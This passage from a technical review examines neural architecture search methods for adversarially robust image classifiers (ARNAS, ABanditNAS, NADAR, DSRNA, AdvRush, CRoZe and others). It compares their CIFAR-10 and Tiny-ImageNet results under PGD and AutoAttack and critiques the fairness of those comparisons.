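| Nowhere | 1-2-4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| Last stage | 1-2-4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| Last stage | 1-2-3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| Last stage | 1-2-2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| First stage | 1-2-2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| Middle stage | 1-2-2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |

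With the usual channel ratio, using a separate cell for the last stage adds only 0.5 points of robust accuracy and slightly lowers clean accuracy. Changing the ratio to 1-2-2 adds another 3.5 points. The table has no network with a 1-2-2 ratio and the same cell everywhere, which is the comparison needed to show that different cells help. At that ratio, changing the position of the separate cell makes a difference of three to five points.

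The new ratio also makes the network slower. ARNAS uses 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, more than twice as many as DARTS, although the two networks are closer in size, with 4.5 million parameters for ARNAS and 3.3 million for DARTS. Ou and colleagues infer that the amount of computation affects robustness.

Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used adversarial training for every network and a budget of 8/255.

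| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| ARNAS | 85.92% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

ARNAS leads by 4.1 points under AutoAttack, but RobNet-free does no better than P-DARTS, whose search did not account for attacks. RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 shrinks to 1.1 points.

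The ARNAS architecture also did well on CIFAR-100, where it kept 29.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.8% for P-DARTS. On Tiny-ImageNet it kept 50.0% under FGSM but only 21.5% under PGD, less than P-DARTS (22.7%) and a wide ResNet (24.8%). These PGD figures don't support Ou and colleagues' claim that the Tiny-ImageNet result proves searched networks can stay robust on harder tasks. The large gap between FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes twenty here, is also a reason to distrust the FGSM figure.

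### Dropping operations, extending networks and varying the attack

Instead of adjusting scores, a search can delete operations as it goes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*, do this with a method called ABanditNAS. It starts with nine operations per connection, including two intended to filter out noise, and searches for six different cells, which allows $9^{60}$ combinations. In each round it samples a network, trains it for one pass against FGSM with a random start, and credits the resulting accuracy to every operation in it. At intervals it drops the operation on each connection with the lowest value of

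$$m + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where $m$ is the operation's running accuracy, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of trials. The second term protects operations that have had few chances. After 132 passes, one operation remains on each connection.

If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the bonus may protect rarely tried operations too strongly. After 27 trials, an operation tried twice gets a bonus of 1.82, and one tried four times gets 1.28. That difference of 0.53 would outweigh almost any difference in accuracy, so the search would at first drop the operations it had tried most often. The best network had 50.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 90.6% on clean images. Chen and colleagues warn that their results are unstable and that these are the best they got. Ou and colleagues later measured only 16.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

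NADAR, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps an existing network and searches only for additions to it. It attaches a new cell to each block of a wide ResNet and adds the two outputs. The search chooses the new cells to reduce the adversarial loss while keeping the combined network's clean loss no higher than the original's. A penalty can also limit the extra computation.

The extended network kept 53.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the wide ResNet, and lost only one point of clean accuracy. But the figures for the wide ResNet match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so newer training may account for part of the gain. The search itself also made a difference, since a version without the separate clean and adversarial objectives, retrained in the same way, reached only 46.0%.

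Li and colleagues did train both networks themselves on Tiny-ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the original. The new cells raised accuracy under PGD by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but training took about twice as long. NADAR is also larger than the 4.4 million parameters Ou and colleagues list, because that figure covers only the added cells and the wide ResNet has another 46.2 million.

All these searches use a single attack strength, although a network that does well at one strength may do poorly at another. In *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023) score candidates at several strengths and look for a high average. Their method, Wsr-NAS, takes about 40% less search time than doing this the straightforward way. They report better overall robustness with little effect on clean accuracy.

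### What the searches cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that the search by Cubuk and colleagues took about 14,000 GPU days, compared with 0.08 for ABanditNAS, which is less than two hours on one GPU. The first figure seems to come from multiplying the 2,000 GPU days of an ordinary reinforcement-learning search by the seven steps of PGD. It is probably too high, because Cubuk and colleagues attacked only half of each batch, but the difference is still very large. ABanditNAS saves time by using a one-step attack and by training one sampled network at a time for a single pass.

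Neither Guo and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues give a total search time. DARTS took four GPU days, and training against seven-step PGD needs about eight times as many gradient computations, so a crude guess for ARNAS is around a month on one GPU of that period. The final network then needs its own adversarial training, which ran for 200 passes over the training data in both studies.

A fast search is of little use if it finds a poor network. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) mentions a method called E2RNAS that takes less than one GPU day but produced networks that kept only 6% to 11% accuracy under PGD.

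### Why shared weights can give the wrong ranking

Most of these savings come from letting candidates share weights. Guo and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that candidates rank in nearly the same order with shared weights as after separate training. But that evidence comes from an earlier study of ordinary NAS, and there are reasons to expect the two rankings to agree less under adversarial training.

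One problem is that the supernet never trains most candidates. With 270 million cells, even 100,000 training batches would use fewer than one cell in 2,600. The search scores the rest with weights trained as part of other candidates. A convolution's weights may have been trained alongside a skip connection that the candidate being scored doesn't have, so that candidate's score depends partly on how much it resembles the ones that were sampled in training.

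Adversarial training adds another problem because the attacks are generated against the network being trained. A candidate trained alone is trained throughout on attacks that target its own weaknesses, but its weights in the supernet have been trained mostly on attacks against other candidates. Three passes of fine-tuning can correct some of this, but candidates that adapt quickly will then rank higher than they should, as networks that train quickly do in ordinary searches.

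Small errors matter because good designs have similar robustness. Suppose that candidate A would reach 49% robust accuracy after separate training and candidate B 48%. If sharing weights adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of two points, B will score higher than A about 36% of the time. Researchers could measure the real error by training a supernet for NAS-Bench-201 and comparing its ranking with that of the separately trained networks in the data from *Robust NAS under adversarial training*.

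Liu, Cheng and Jin acknowledge that scores based on shared weights may be unreliable and try to improve them. Their method evolves networks within an adversarially trained supernet. It tests each candidate on part of the validation set, which is fast but noisy. It also tests some candidates on the whole set and trains a small model on those results to predict the scores of the others. The search then uses the prediction as an additional objective.

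This reduces the noise from testing on too few images, but the score may still be misleading because both tests use weights from the same supernet.

### Small networks and one-time training

Recent methods focus more on phones and other small devices. The survey *HERCULES* notes that searches for such hardware are starting to consider robustness and efficiency together, although many still treat them separately. Greater robustness often requires a larger network, so *LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a gradient-based search to find networks that are both small and robust. On NAS-RobBench-201, however, LRNAS did worse than random search.

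*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) aims to reduce the computation needed to produce many small networks for different devices. Its supernet, built from ResNet or MobileNet blocks, contains more than $10^{19}$ networks of different widths and depths. The method first trains the largest network adversarially, then uses it as the teacher for the smaller ones, training them to match its output probabilities on both clean and attacked images.

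Choosing the smaller networks at random during training, much as RobNet does, worked badly. The researchers tested 2,000 of them on CIFAR-10, and even the most accurate was about 13% below a separately trained ResNet-50 on both clean and attacked images. ProARD therefore introduces small networks gradually. It starts by varying only layer width, then varies depth as well, and finally the number of channels inside each block. Mousavi and colleagues report that this raised clean accuracy by 13% and robust accuracy by 14% compared with random sampling.

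They also report a 60-fold reduction in computation. The size of the reduction depends on how many networks someone needs, because the supernet needs training only once, while training networks separately takes more computation with every extra device.

ProARD also avoids part of the ranking problem. RobNet and ARNAS discard the shared weights and retrain the chosen network, so a high score in the supernet may not carry over. ProARD deploys the shared weights themselves, so testing a candidate measures the network that will run on the device. To save time, the search uses a model that predicts clean and robust accuracy, with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. That error could still put two good networks in the wrong order, but attacking the last few candidates directly would show which is better, with no further training.

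## Can robustness be estimated from a formula instead of an attack?

Feng and colleagues estimate that training a candidate adversarially takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. Even the small networks in NAS-RobBench-201, the benchmark of adversarially trained designs, needed about 1.8 GPU hours each, so a search that trained 1,000 of them would take about 77 GPU days. Sharing weights reduces the time, but Feng and colleagues still needed 8.5 GPU days to train a supernet for the DARTS search space adversarially and search it. Shared weights may also rank the candidates wrongly.

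Some researchers estimate robustness with a formula and add the estimate to the objective of a gradient-based search. Others use a formula to score untrained networks and train only the one with the best score. Both approaches save a lot of computation, but on CIFAR-10 the networks they find are usually only one or two percentage points more accurate under attack than those from searches that ignore attacks.

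### Adding a robustness term to DARTS

DARTS adjusts its operation scores $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, subtract a measure of robustness $R$ from that loss:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) - \gamma R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha),$$

where $w^*(\alpha)$ again stands for the weights with the lowest training loss, and $\gamma = 0.01$. Accuracy under attack can't serve as $R$, because it is a count of correct answers and has no useful gradient. Hosseini and colleagues tried two substitutes.

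One uses the network's Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry $J_{kj}$ gives the rate at which the score of class $k$ changes with colour value $j$. If each colour value may change by at most $\epsilon$, a class score can change by at most about

$$\epsilon \sum_j |J_{kj}|,$$

and $R$ is minus the average of this quantity over classes and images. The arithmetic is the same as for the simple linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. Calculating the full table takes one gradient computation per class. To save time, Hosseini and colleagues estimate its size from gradients of random combinations of the class scores.

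This measure can improve without the network becoming more robust. Halving every class score halves the Jacobian but changes no decision, so every attack that worked before still works. The ordinary loss discourages very small scores, but the search may still improve the measure somewhat by making the network less confident.

The other substitute is a certified bound, a guarantee that no attack below a certain strength can change the network's answer. Finding the exact limit is impractical, so the method encloses each operation between two linear functions. For example, a ReLU outputs $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so for inputs between −1 and 3, its output lies between $0.75x$ and $0.75(x+1)$. Batch normalisation is already linear once its averages are fixed, so its two bounds are the same. The method multiplies each operation's bounds by the operation's weight in the mixture and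 passes them through the network. The resulting lower bound on the output is a smooth function of the operation scores, so gradient descent can raise it.

On CIFAR-10, the average certificate was 0.0049 for the network found this way and 0.0024 for RobNet-large. If colour values run from 0 to 1, 0.0049 is about 1.2 brightness levels out of 255, well below the usual budget of 8. A network chosen to maximise a bound should score well on it, so this comparison is not very informative. The Jacobian version's result is more interesting, because it reached 0.0048 without computing certificates during the search.

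### Curvature and Lipschitz constants

AdvRush penalises curvature instead of slope. As Jung and colleagues explain, it uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{max}$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. AdvRush approximates it from two gradients:

$$\lambda_{max} \approx \left\| \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\|, \quad z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}.$$

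Here $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the distance moved along it. If the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (2.4, 1.3) over a distance of 0.1, the change has length 0.5, so the estimated curvature is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

An attacker can exploit both slope and curvature. AdvRush's term doesn't measure slope and the Jacobian term in DSRNA doesn't measure curvature, so a network could do well on either one and still be easy to attack. Researchers also disagree about whether a smooth loss helps or hurts robustness.

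RACL, a method from 2020, limits the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Unlike a slope measured at one image, this applies to changes of any size. According to Jung and colleagues, RACL reduces the constant by constraining the architecture's parameters within a supernet.

The operation scores affect the limit on an edge's constant. Suppose an edge gives equal weight to a convolution with constant 3 and a skip connection with constant 1. The edge's constant is then at most 2, and two such edges in a row have a constant of at most 4. Shifting the weights to 0.2 for the convolution and 0.8 for the skip connection lowers these limits to 1.4 and 1.96. But the limits multiply from layer to layer, so they can become very large in a deep network even if its output is quite stable around real images.

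### What these searches found

Hosseini and colleagues report the largest gains. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their certified-bound network kept 60.2% accuracy and their Jacobian network 59.8%, compared with 52.7% for RobNet-free. Under 60 steps of the Carlini and Wagner attack, both kept about 63%, while no competing network kept more than 47.2%. The certified-bound search took 4 GPU days. The Jacobian search was faster, but the paper reports its time as both 1.0 and 0.4 GPU days.

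These results are hard to reconcile with the clean accuracies of 97.4% and 97.5%. Accuracies this high are typical of standard training, and the main text describes the usual DARTS training recipe, which doesn't use attacks. Yet 20 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced NSGA-Net to 0% accuracy after standard training. The clean and robust figures may come from differently trained networks. Otherwise, the most likely explanations are masked gradients or an attack with a smaller budget than the paper states.

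Feng and colleagues report more ordinary accuracy for a DSRNA network after adversarial training, with 80.9% on clean images and 49.1% under 20-step PGD. RACL reached 52.2% under the same attack, about a point more than P-DARTS (51.3%), which has no robustness term.

AdvRush's advantage on ImageNet was also small. After a fast form of adversarial training, it kept 10.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 10.2% for P-DARTS. It did better against adversarial examples made on other networks. On CIFAR-10, it kept 66.1% accuracy on examples made on the network that Feng and colleagues had found with their own formula, while that network kept 64.2% on examples made on AdvRush. Feng and colleagues point out that their network did beat DSRNA and RACL in such pairings.

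### Why an untrained network might reveal anything

Scoring a network before training seems hopeless, since its weights are still random. The best theoretical reason to try is the neural tangent kernel, a table that describes how training on one image affects the network's output on another. Its entry for images $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \big\langle \nabla_w f(x_i),\, \nabla_w f(x_j) \big\rangle.$$

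If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. If they are at right angles, a small step on one image leaves the other's output unchanged.

With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the outputs $f$ approach the labels $y$ according to

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -K(f - y),$$

where $K$ is the whole table. The error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K$, and each part shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. With eigenvalues of 2 and 0.1, for example, the first part has practically vanished at $t = 10$, while 37% of the second remains. The smallest eigenvalue therefore determines how long the slowest part takes to learn.

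In an infinitely wide network, the kernel $K$ stays the same throughout training, so the random starting weights determine how the network will learn. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* extends this theory to attacked images. For very wide networks with two classes, it proves that the expected error under attack is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most of the order of

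$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} y}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of training images and $y$ the list of their labels, each 1 or −1. For standard training, $\tilde{K}$ is the kernel of the attacked images. For purely adversarial training, it is the kernel of images attacked twice, with the second attack starting where the first stopped. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gives a mixture of kernels.

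Because $y^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} y$ is at most $N/\lambda_{min}$, the first term is at most $L/\sqrt{\lambda_{min}}$, where $\lambda_{min}$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of $\tilde{K}$. For a given depth, a search should therefore select designs with a large $\lambda_{min}$ on attacked images. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't be used to predict accuracy. It also covers only the choice of activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes, whereas DARTS cells also have pooling and branches.

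### CRoZe compares two versions of a network

Ha, Kim and Hwang, in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, published in 2023, introduced a score called CRoZe. It measures how differently an untrained network behaves when someone disturbs both its weights and its input. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the network random weights, and make a copy with each layer's weights shifted in the direction that raises the loss.
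2. Use FGSM on the copy to make altered images.
3. Run the original network on clean images and the copy on altered ones, and take one training step with each.
4. Compare the two networks layer by layer.

For layer $m$, let $z_m$ be the features, $\theta_m$ the weights after the training step and $g_m$ the gradient, with a superscript $r$ for the disturbed copy. The score is

$$\sum_m \big(1 + \cos(z_m, z_m^r)\big)\big(1 + \cos(\theta_m, \theta_m^r)\big)\,\big|\cos(g_m, g_m^r)\big|,$$

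where the cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A layer with cosines of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.5 adds 1.9 × 1.99 × 0.5 = 1.89, out of a possible 4. If the gradients are at right angles, the layer adds nothing, however similar its features are.

The CRoZe formula adds up the contributions of all layers without dividing by the number of layers. Fifteen layers that contribute 1.5 each therefore score higher (22.5) than ten that contribute 1.9 each (19). A high score may partly reflect the size of the network.

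### A score that needs no attack

CRoZe still has to make adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid even that, and started from a bound on the loss on attacked images after training:

$$\text{loss after training} \le e^{-\hat{\lambda} t} \times \text{loss before training},$$

where $\hat{\lambda}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on attacked images. They replaced the loss before training with AdvRush's curvature estimate, and $-\hat{\lambda}$ with $\lambda$, the corresponding eigenvalue for clean images. A minus sign in front makes higher scores better:

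$$R = -e^{\lambda t} \times \left\| \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\|.$$

Only clean images and random weights enter the formula. In practice $t$ is a constant, set to 5 million, that balances the two factors.

The change of sign in the exponent is the weak point. It relies on the assumption that designs with a large eigenvalue on clean images have a small one on attacked images, although the two sets of images look almost the same. In the proof, $\hat{\lambda}$ equals $-\lambda$ plus other terms, including a margin that may differ between designs. Because the margin can vary, the equation can hold for any pair of eigenvalues. For example, if three designs had clean and attacked eigenvalues of 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 3 and 3, margins of 2, 4 and 6 would satisfy the equation, even though the eigenvalues rise together.

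Feng and colleagues also don't calculate the smallest eigenvalue. They use the average of all the kernel's entries, which can move the opposite way. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand kernel has a higher average (0.95 against 0.5) but a lower smallest eigenvalue (0.1 against 1). This could explain why the reversed sign works. In tests on 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space, a high average went with low robustness. The kernel scores in *Robust NAS under adversarial training* have a similar problem. They use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, to estimate the smallest eigenvalue, but this norm is also higher for the left-hand kernel (1.90 against 1.41).

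The curvature factor represents the adversarial loss well only if the input gradient lines up with the most curved direction. Feng and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which this alignment was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, where 1 is perfect. Their score, however, uses untrained networks. They also set $h = 50$, which moves each colour value by about 0.9 on the network's input scale if the formula scales each image separately. That is many times the usual attack budget, so the result is a poor measure of curvature close to the image.

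Feng and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well their score ranks networks. A formula that orders a share $p$ of the pairs of networks correctly has $\tau = 2p - 1$. Their score reached 0.33 on the 223 networks, so it ordered about two pairs in three correctly. The next best formula, SynFlow, reached 0.23. The kernel average alone, with its sign reversed, would reach 0.29, so the curvature factor adds little to the ranking. Changing $h$ from 0.5 to 5,000 made no difference.

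### R-Score

*TRNAS* (2025) combines a score for untrained networks with an evolutionary search. The score, called R-Score, measures a network's "linear activation capability", which reflects how sensitive the network is to small local changes, and the consistency of its features. A selection step keeps candidates that are both robust and compact. The search scores about 1,000 new networks and takes 0.02 GPU days, or about half an hour on one GPU.

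The supplement to *TRNAS* criticises the earlier formulas for giving the same score to networks with clearly different robustness. CRoZe could evaluate only 79.3% of the networks in the test, compared with 98.8% for the score of Feng and colleagues and 100% for R-Score. In a plot of the second formula, the repeated scores lie near $-10^{100}$. The exponential probably grew too large for the computer and was replaced by a fixed limit, a fault that would be easy to fix.

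### The networks that the formulas chose

Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random DARTS architectures and adversarially trained the highest-scoring one. The table compares it with other networks on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. GradNorm, which measures gradient size, and SynFlow are older formulas for predicting ordinary accuracy. The GradNorm, SynFlow and CRoZe results come from the CRoZe paper, so the training may differ.

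| Search | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Search cost (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS, no robustness term | 85.37% | 48.52% | 0.3 |
| DSRNA | 80.93% | 44.87% | 0.4 |
| RACL | 83.97% | 48.59% | 0.5 |
| SynFlow | 77.08% | 42.45% | 0.1 |
| GradNorm | 81.61% | 46.69% | 0.1 |
| CRoZe | 84.28% | 48.14% | 0.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | 85.60% | 49.97% | 0.017 |

The new score's 1.5-point lead over P-DARTS in the table comes from its best run, which kept 52.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Two repeated searches averaged 51.98%, 0.7 points above P-DARTS. TRNAS averaged 52.96% over 20 searches, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so it seems to be about a point better than the new score, unless its training recipe explains the difference.

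The results on other datasets vary more. On CIFAR-100, the architecture that Feng and colleagues chose kept 29.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above GradNorm (25.58%) and P-DARTS (24.07%). On Tiny-ImageNet it kept only 15.7% under PGD, against 22.7% for P-DARTS. CRoZe's result on that dataset is 6.1% in one paper and 17.3% in the other, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

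The fairest test compares the formula with an adversarially trained supernet in the same search space. After separate adversarial training, the network chosen by the formula kept 52.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the one chosen by the supernet kept 50.8%. The formula therefore gave at least comparable results, and it took 25 minutes instead of 8.5 GPU days. Comparing only one network from each method doesn't prove that the formula ranks designs better.

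Further savings on the search hardly matter, because the chosen network still needs its own adversarial training.

### Testing the formulas on every design

Jung and colleagues tested the Jacobian and Hessian measures on all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201. They calculated each measure with random weights and with trained weights, using ten batches of 256 images, and compared the resulting rankings with the rankings by accuracy under attack. Both measures predicted the accuracy rankings well under FGSM, and under the other attacks at small budgets. At larger budgets the agreement disappeared, especially under APGD.

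Slopes and curvature predict the results of FGSM but not those of APGD, possibly because they describe the loss only close to the original image and APGD moves away from it. Strong attacks also left many of these networks with almost no accuracy to predict, which could be another explanation. Calculating the same measures for the adversarially trained networks in NAS-RobBench-201 would help to separate the two explanations.

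*Robust NAS under adversarial training* found that kernels built on attacked images predicted the accuracy of adversarially trained networks notably better than ordinary kernels did, and that the correlation rose with the strength of the attack. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, although the scores only approximate the eigenvalue used in the theory. Kernels built with FGSM generally did better than those built with PGD, and FGSM also takes less computation.

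Ha and colleagues included the number of parameters, an important baseline that such tests often lack. The table shows rank correlations with the accuracy of adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks on CIFAR-10. NASWOT is another formula for estimating ordinary accuracy, and gives higher scores to networks that respond differently to different images.

| Score | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner |
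|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.220 |
| Number of parameters | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.182 |
| SynFlow | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.383 | 0.202 |
| GradNorm | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.264 |
| NASWOT | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.280 | 0.240 |

CRoZe is the best of these formulas at predicting accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, but counting parameters does nearly as well and takes no computation. The other formulas also seem to give higher scores to networks with more weights. R-Score, for example, is higher for convolutions than for pooling. Of the 1,000 designs that Feng and colleagues examined, most of the 100 with the highest scores had many operations with weights and no skip connections. They acknowledge that these designs may be scored too highly, since networks without skip connections are often hard to train.

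### What a rank correlation can hide

As with the rankings by clean and robust accuracy, a high correlation over a whole search space may tell us little about the best designs. Suppose a formula perfectly separates the better half of the designs from the worse half but orders the designs within each half at random. Its rank correlation would be 0.75, higher than any in the table, and its Kendall's $\tau$ would be 0.5, but the design it ranked first would be a random pick from the better half.

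A low correlation can also understate a formula's usefulness. The score of Feng and colleagues had a $\tau$ of only 0.33, but the network it ranked highest among the 223 kept 42.9% accuracy under seven-step PGD. The networks that *TRNAS* plots from this collection range from about 38% to 43%, so the score's top choice seems to be close to the best.

The most direct way to check a formula is to look up the design it picks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* did this on CIFAR-10 with four formulas. One of them, KNAS, used a kernel built on images attacked with PGD. The attack in the table is PGD at 8/255.

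| Formula | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| KNAS | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| Best design in the benchmark | 79.4% | 48.2% |

EigenNAS and NASWOT have identical results under every attack, so they probably picked the same design. Three of the four formulas matched random search, at about 47%. Without the benchmark, random search's 150 lookups would have required about 275 GPU hours of adversarial training, so matching it with a formula saves substantial computation. Relying on a single formula is still risky, since NASI picked a design about ten points worse than the best one.

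The R-Score search matched the best design after 130 evaluations, but *TRNAS* describes that number as a best case, so it is unclear how often the search would succeed.

Formulas may be more useful for shortlisting designs than for choosing the best one. Suppose that scores and robust accuracies both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The highest-scoring of 1,000 designs would then be, on average, about as robust as the best of 12 random ones. Adversarially training the ten highest-scoring designs and keeping the one most robust to attack would do about as well as training 160 random designs and choosing among them in the same way. The advantage would shrink if the formula is mainly useful for identifying poor designs, but attacking the trained networks would still reveal a choice as bad as NASI's.

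## Do the reported gains survive stronger attacks and fair comparisons?

After adversarial training, the networks found by most searches for robustness beat the one found by P-DARTS, whose search ignores attacks, by zero to four percentage points. A better architecture could explain a lead of that size, but so could a larger network, a better training recipe, a weak attack or a lucky training run. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack shows that one network is hardly robust but doesn't change the ranking of the others. Most of the claimed gains shrink when the networks also have equal size and computation.

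### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires networks that match approximately in both parameter count and computation. ARNAS and AdvRush have similar parameter counts, at 4.5 million and 4.2 million, but ARNAS needs almost twice as many operations per image.

Networks being compared also need the same adversarial training, since DARTS's scores in two papers differed by 5.5 points. But a shared recipe can be unfair if it suits some networks badly. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, trained more than 20 networks on ImageNet with one fast recipe. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, reached only 21% clean accuracy. With a recipe adjusted to it, it has reached 68% on clean images and 42% under AutoAttack.

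In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained each network three times and found that accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.29 points between runs. A half-point lead may therefore be real, but one run per network can't establish it.

The last requirement is a control group of random architectures from the same search space, because a good space can make any search method look effective. Devaguptapu and colleagues included such a group and found that random DARTS cells did better than searched ones, though only after standard training.

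| Comparison | Similar size and computation | Same training | Repeated runs | AutoAttack | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet (Guo and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| DSRNA (Hosseini and colleagues) | Mostly | No | Yes, 5 | No | No |
| ARNAS (Ou and colleagues) | Size only | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| NERO-Net (Valentim and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, 10 | Yes | No |
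| Searches on NAS-RobBench-201 | No | Yes | Yes, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Retest by Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, 3 | Yes | No |

None of these comparisons meets every condition. Only the searches on NAS-RobBench-201 have a full random control, and the best of them beat random search by about one point.

### PGD scores beside AutoAttack scores

Ou and colleagues ran the widest check of earlier claims, attacking networks found by seven robust search methods with both PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

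| Network | Operations per image (millions) | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 547 | 58.74% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | 551 | 59.12% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | 336 | 54.49% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| RACL | 569 | 59.29% | 52.13% | 48.59% |
| RobNet-free | 800 | 59.22% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| AdvRush | 669 | 59.98% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
| NADAR | 700 | 60.46% | 53.43% | 50.44% |
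| ABanditNAS | 794 | 81.31% | 50.51% | 16.03% |
| ARNAS | 1,270 | 62.45% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

Eight of the nine networks lose 2.8 to 4.2 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, and all three attacks rank these eight in the same order. So the PGD scores in these papers were somewhat too high, but rarely misleading about which network was better.

ABanditNAS is the exception. Its accuracy falls from 50.5% under 20 steps of PGD to 45.7% under 100 steps, 29.3% under the self-adjusting version of PGD and 16.0% under AutoAttack. Ou and colleagues conclude that its training never made it robust. ABanditNAS's search trained candidates on one-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues had shown that such training can produce networks that resist only FGSM. If the final network was also trained on one-step attacks, that would explain the drop in accuracy.

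One exception in nine matters because a search picks the candidate with the highest score. A search that chose among these nine networks by FGSM accuracy would pick ABanditNAS, the worst of them. *$A^{3}D$* (2022) describes a platform that searches for strong attacks as well as robust networks. In its experiments, a random search guided by FGSM found a network that kept 41.6% accuracy under a strong attack, while one guided by the strong attack itself found a network that kept 49.4%. The test favours the second network because it uses the same attack that guided that network's search, so the true gain is probably smaller than this 7.8-point difference.

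DSRNA scored eleven points lower under PGD in the retest than in its own paper, and under AutoAttack it is less robust than DARTS, the method it was designed to improve. However, the retested network has 2.0 million parameters and the original had 3.5 million, so the two may not share an architecture. The original FGSM score of 69.9% isn't comparable either, because Hosseini and colleagues used a perturbation budget of about 2/255 for that attack.

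RobNet-free and RACL lead P-DARTS by less than 0.1 points under AutoAttack, and AdvRush leads it by 0.8 points. Only NADAR and ARNAS lead by more. NADAR's scores match those in its own paper to one decimal place, so Ou and colleagues probably did not retrain it.

### Matching size and computation

Differences in computation may also explain ARNAS's lead in the table of AutoAttack scores. The networks that use more operations per image are mostly more robust, including those whose searches ignored attacks. Leaving out ABanditNAS and NADAR (whose figures seem to cover only its added cells), the rank correlation between operations per image and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.89, though a correlation across seven networks proves little.

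Ou and colleagues see the extra computation as an advantage of their search space, because it comes from an unusual channel ratio that is part of the design. That is reasonable for someone with enough computing power. But P-DARTS might gain much of the same benefit if it were given enough extra channels to need as many operations, and they did not test this.

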